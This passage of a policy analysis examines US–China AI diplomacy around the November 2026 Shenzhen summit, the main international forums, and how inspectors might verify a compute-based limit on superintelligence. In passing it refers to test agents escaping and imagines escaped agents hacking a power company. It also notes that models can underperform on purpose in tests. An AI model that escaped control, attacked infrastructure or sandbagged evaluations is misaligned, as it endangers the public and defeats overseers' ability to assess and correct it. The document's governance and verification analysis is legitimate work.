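| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | A pledge to cooperate more, with different accounts of the details |

The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons is clear but covers only one decision. It has no means of verification and leaves companies free to train any model. The Geneva dialogue had not met again by November 2025, according to AI Safety in China.

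At the September summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This is the most practical result of the talks so far. If an American company's test agents escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might at first take this for an attack by the US government. An American official who could quickly explain what had happened and which servers the agents were using might prevent retaliation and help engineers stop the agents. The governments have not published which incidents would require a call or how quickly it would have to be made.

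According to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*, Xi told Trump at the White House that both countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. Trump, by contrast, said that the US would not be "putting on brakes", that it led China by at least a year, and that he was "not looking to open it up". It is unclear whether the dialogue scheduled for November took place.

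### Different accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported after the November meeting that the two leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with strong interest, but he did not define it. His administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so his remark does not show that they discussed systems that surpass people.

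The Chinese record is shorter. The summary in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* includes a promise of greater cooperation on AI, alongside drug controls, but no list of guardrails. Xinhua reported that Xi had called on both countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, but this was his request rather than a joint commitment.

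Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

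If China confirms this, the understanding would go well beyond the one on nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean that an officer studies each target, or that an officer approves a hundred targets in a minute. The rule would also not apply to a company's experimental agents, the kind involved in the known escapes.

### The UN, Paris and other forums

China wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI. The UN General Assembly's resolution 79/325 (2025) set the terms for a scientific panel of 40 experts, which assesses evidence on AI and reports every year, and a global dialogue among governments. Neither body can make rules for developers. A Chinese vice foreign minister endorsed both in September 2025 and said that WAICO could complement them. That same week, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the US would "totally reject" centralised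 control and global governance of AI by international bodies.

The first UN dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Graylin and colleagues report that most of the non-governmental groups that sent in submissions ranked safety first, while governments prioritized building capacity. WAICO's agenda therefore matches what many governments say they want, and moving a debate on superintelligence to the UN would not by itself make the subject a priority.

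On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His call is not binding. Four days earlier, in Shenzhen, Trump had said the US opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

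The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security involves some of the right companies but few governments. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Neither the US nor China signed. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

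| Forum | China | US government | What it could do about superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and dialogue | Supports them | Rejects global governance of AI | Assess the evidence and discuss it |
| WAICO | Founder and host | Not a member | Create a working group or promote standards |
| Paris Call | Did not sign | Did not sign | Encourage voluntary tests and alerts |
| G20 technology ministers | Took part | Took part | Little, since the focus is on innovation and skills |
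| Bilateral talks | Takes part | Takes part | Report incidents, and perhaps agree on limits later |

The G20 ministers, including those of China and the EU, agreed on a statement on emerging technologies on 2 September. The Washington Examiner opinion article *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents it as the start of an American answer to WAICO. China and the US can evidently agree on a text when it promotes technology. The EU and, under Biden, the US also signed the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, but it does not limit AI capabilities either.

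### What inspectors would have to check

A limit on superintelligence has to restrict what is needed to build it. The most detailed proposal for such a limit is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

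Simple arithmetic shows how the two figures fit together. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might achieve 40 per cent of that during training:

training time in seconds = training compute ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

An unmonitored group of 16 chips would need about five years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is too slow to matter much, but a group of a thousand could reach it in 29 days.

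The treaty's limit is strict by current standards. Kimi K2 and GLM-5, which anyone can already download, seem to exceed it but fall below the EU's threshold, so the treaty would prohibit training them again. The limit would also have to be lowered over time. If developers got twice as much ability from each operation every year, then after three years a training run at the limit would produce a model as capable as one that had once required eight times as much computation.

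Chips are the best place for inspections to start because few companies can make advanced ones. Inspectors could compare manufacturers' production and sales records with the chips they found in data centres. Outsiders can estimate a large factory's output but can't locate every chip it has sold. Smuggled chips and undeclared domestic production would be the main gaps.

Large data centres are visible from outside. A hundred thousand H100 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold, in 29 days. They would draw about 150 megawatts, including cooling, and satellites can see the substations and cooling equipment this requires. A thousand chips would draw only about 1.5 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial building's power supply could provide. Outside observation could therefore help enforce a limit near California's threshold, but not one near the draft treaty's.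 A government could also divide a large run among many small sites, though this would slow the run.

Training runs are much harder to check because the same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions. A developer could save copies of its model at regular intervals during training. Inspectors would choose two neighbouring copies, repeat the training between them and see whether they got the same result. This would take only a small part of the original computation, but the inspectors would need the developer's data and code, or a secure computer that both sides trusted. It also would not detect a run on undeclared chips.

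Testing a model's abilities requires access to the model. Outsiders can test a released model, but a government could hide a stronger one, and models can underperform on purpose. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would reserve the most demanding checks for models that cross an early-warning threshold. This would save effort but still depend on reliable tests.

Research into more efficient training is the hardest to monitor because it may need only a few people and a modest number of chips. The draft treaty would also restrict some of this research. Enforcing that would mean interviewing scientists and reading their records, which would be far more intrusive than counting chips.

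### Export controls and the problem of declaring chips

American export controls can both help and hinder verification. They limit the number of advanced chips in China, so inspectors would have fewer to find. But Graylin's contacts in Shanghai said Chinese companies still train frontier models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, through partners outside China. Other governments can find and inspect those partners' sites fairly easily. If Washington cut off that access, more training would move to Huawei's chips inside China, where inspectors would need Beijing's consent. The contacts put those chips about two generations behind the best foreign ones, but Huawei is compensating by linking up to 8,192 of them in one system.

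A chip count would also require China to declare chips that the US thinks it should not have. A company that truthfully reported 20,000 smuggled chips could expose its suppliers to prosecution and itself to sanctions, so the companies with the most smuggled chips would have the strongest reason to lie. An agreement would therefore probably need an amnesty for declared chips, which would be unpopular in Congress.

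Chinese officials and companies see the controls as a reason not to trust Washington. The request Graylin heard most often was to remove companies from American sanctions and export lists, and several of the people he met doubted that the US would honour an agreement. The timing of the latest restrictions probably added to this distrust. Washington tightened its chip controls days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

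Chinese laboratories also argue that a shortage of chips makes them less safe because it leaves less computing power for tests. This may be true of some tests, but they would not necessarily use extra chips for safety. Graylin found that the laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, so a company with more chips and no new rules might train a bigger model instead.

The American obstacle is more direct, because inspectors would see how American companies train their models. The draft treaty's supporters accept that it could expose sensitive information and would give up the US lead, while Trump wants to protect that information and keep the lead. China's stated position leaves more room for an agreement, since Xi has repeatedly called for human control, but China has not said that it would admit inspectors. Its emphasis on national sovereignty suggests that this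 would be a difficult concession.

### Weather warnings or runaway AI first?

In *Qiushi*, Qing Yuan advises beginning with less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings, partly because of a perceived loss of trust. Qing Yuan blames export controls and exclusive clubs for this loss, which has held up work on military AI and joint risk assessment.

Graylin recommended a middle course. He thought proposals about loss of control were unlikely to win support in China, and that the two countries were more likely to cooperate against criminals and terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. But he wrote before TC260's 2026 Framework and the *Qiushi* article, and Xi has since raised human control with Trump twice. Loss of control is probably easier to discuss now than it was in July.

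China and the US have good reasons to deal with loss of control early. Neither government wants an AI system that nobody controls, so they have more in common on this issue than on military AI, where each hopes for an advantage. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading security think tank, is sharply critical of American policy, but according to AI Safety in China, she names two global risks: loss of control, and the risk that technological uncertainty will lead great powers to misjudge each other. Both would happen at once if an AI agent escaped and one government mistook it for an attack by the other.

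Cooperation on weather warnings would also not build the kind of trust that an agreement on superintelligence needs. It would show that Chinese and American meteorologists can work together, but the agreement depends on whether each side can detect the other's cheating, which governments learn by checking each other's compliance.

Graylin cites the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 as a precedent. The US and the Soviet Union remained adversaries and kept their ships, but they agreed on rules to keep encounters between their navies from turning into battles. A similar agreement on AI could define an incident, set a deadline for reporting it and list the technical details each side must share. Some of the people Graylin met in Shanghai also supported, without his prompting, an international standard for safety tests modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Neither idea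 requires China to limit the pace of its AI development or the US to hand over an AI model.

The September incident channel would be the natural place to start, and the two governments could also use it to work on weather warnings if that kept officials talking. They could later add advance notice of training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, which usually need data centres that satellites can see. Early nuclear arms control was similar in that the 1972 limits on missiles relied largely on satellites, and the superpowers accepted extensive on-site inspections only in 1987. The main objection to copying this method is that 15 years may be too long to wait, because Qing already fears an intelligence explosion and Chinese and American companies are working on AI that can improve itself.
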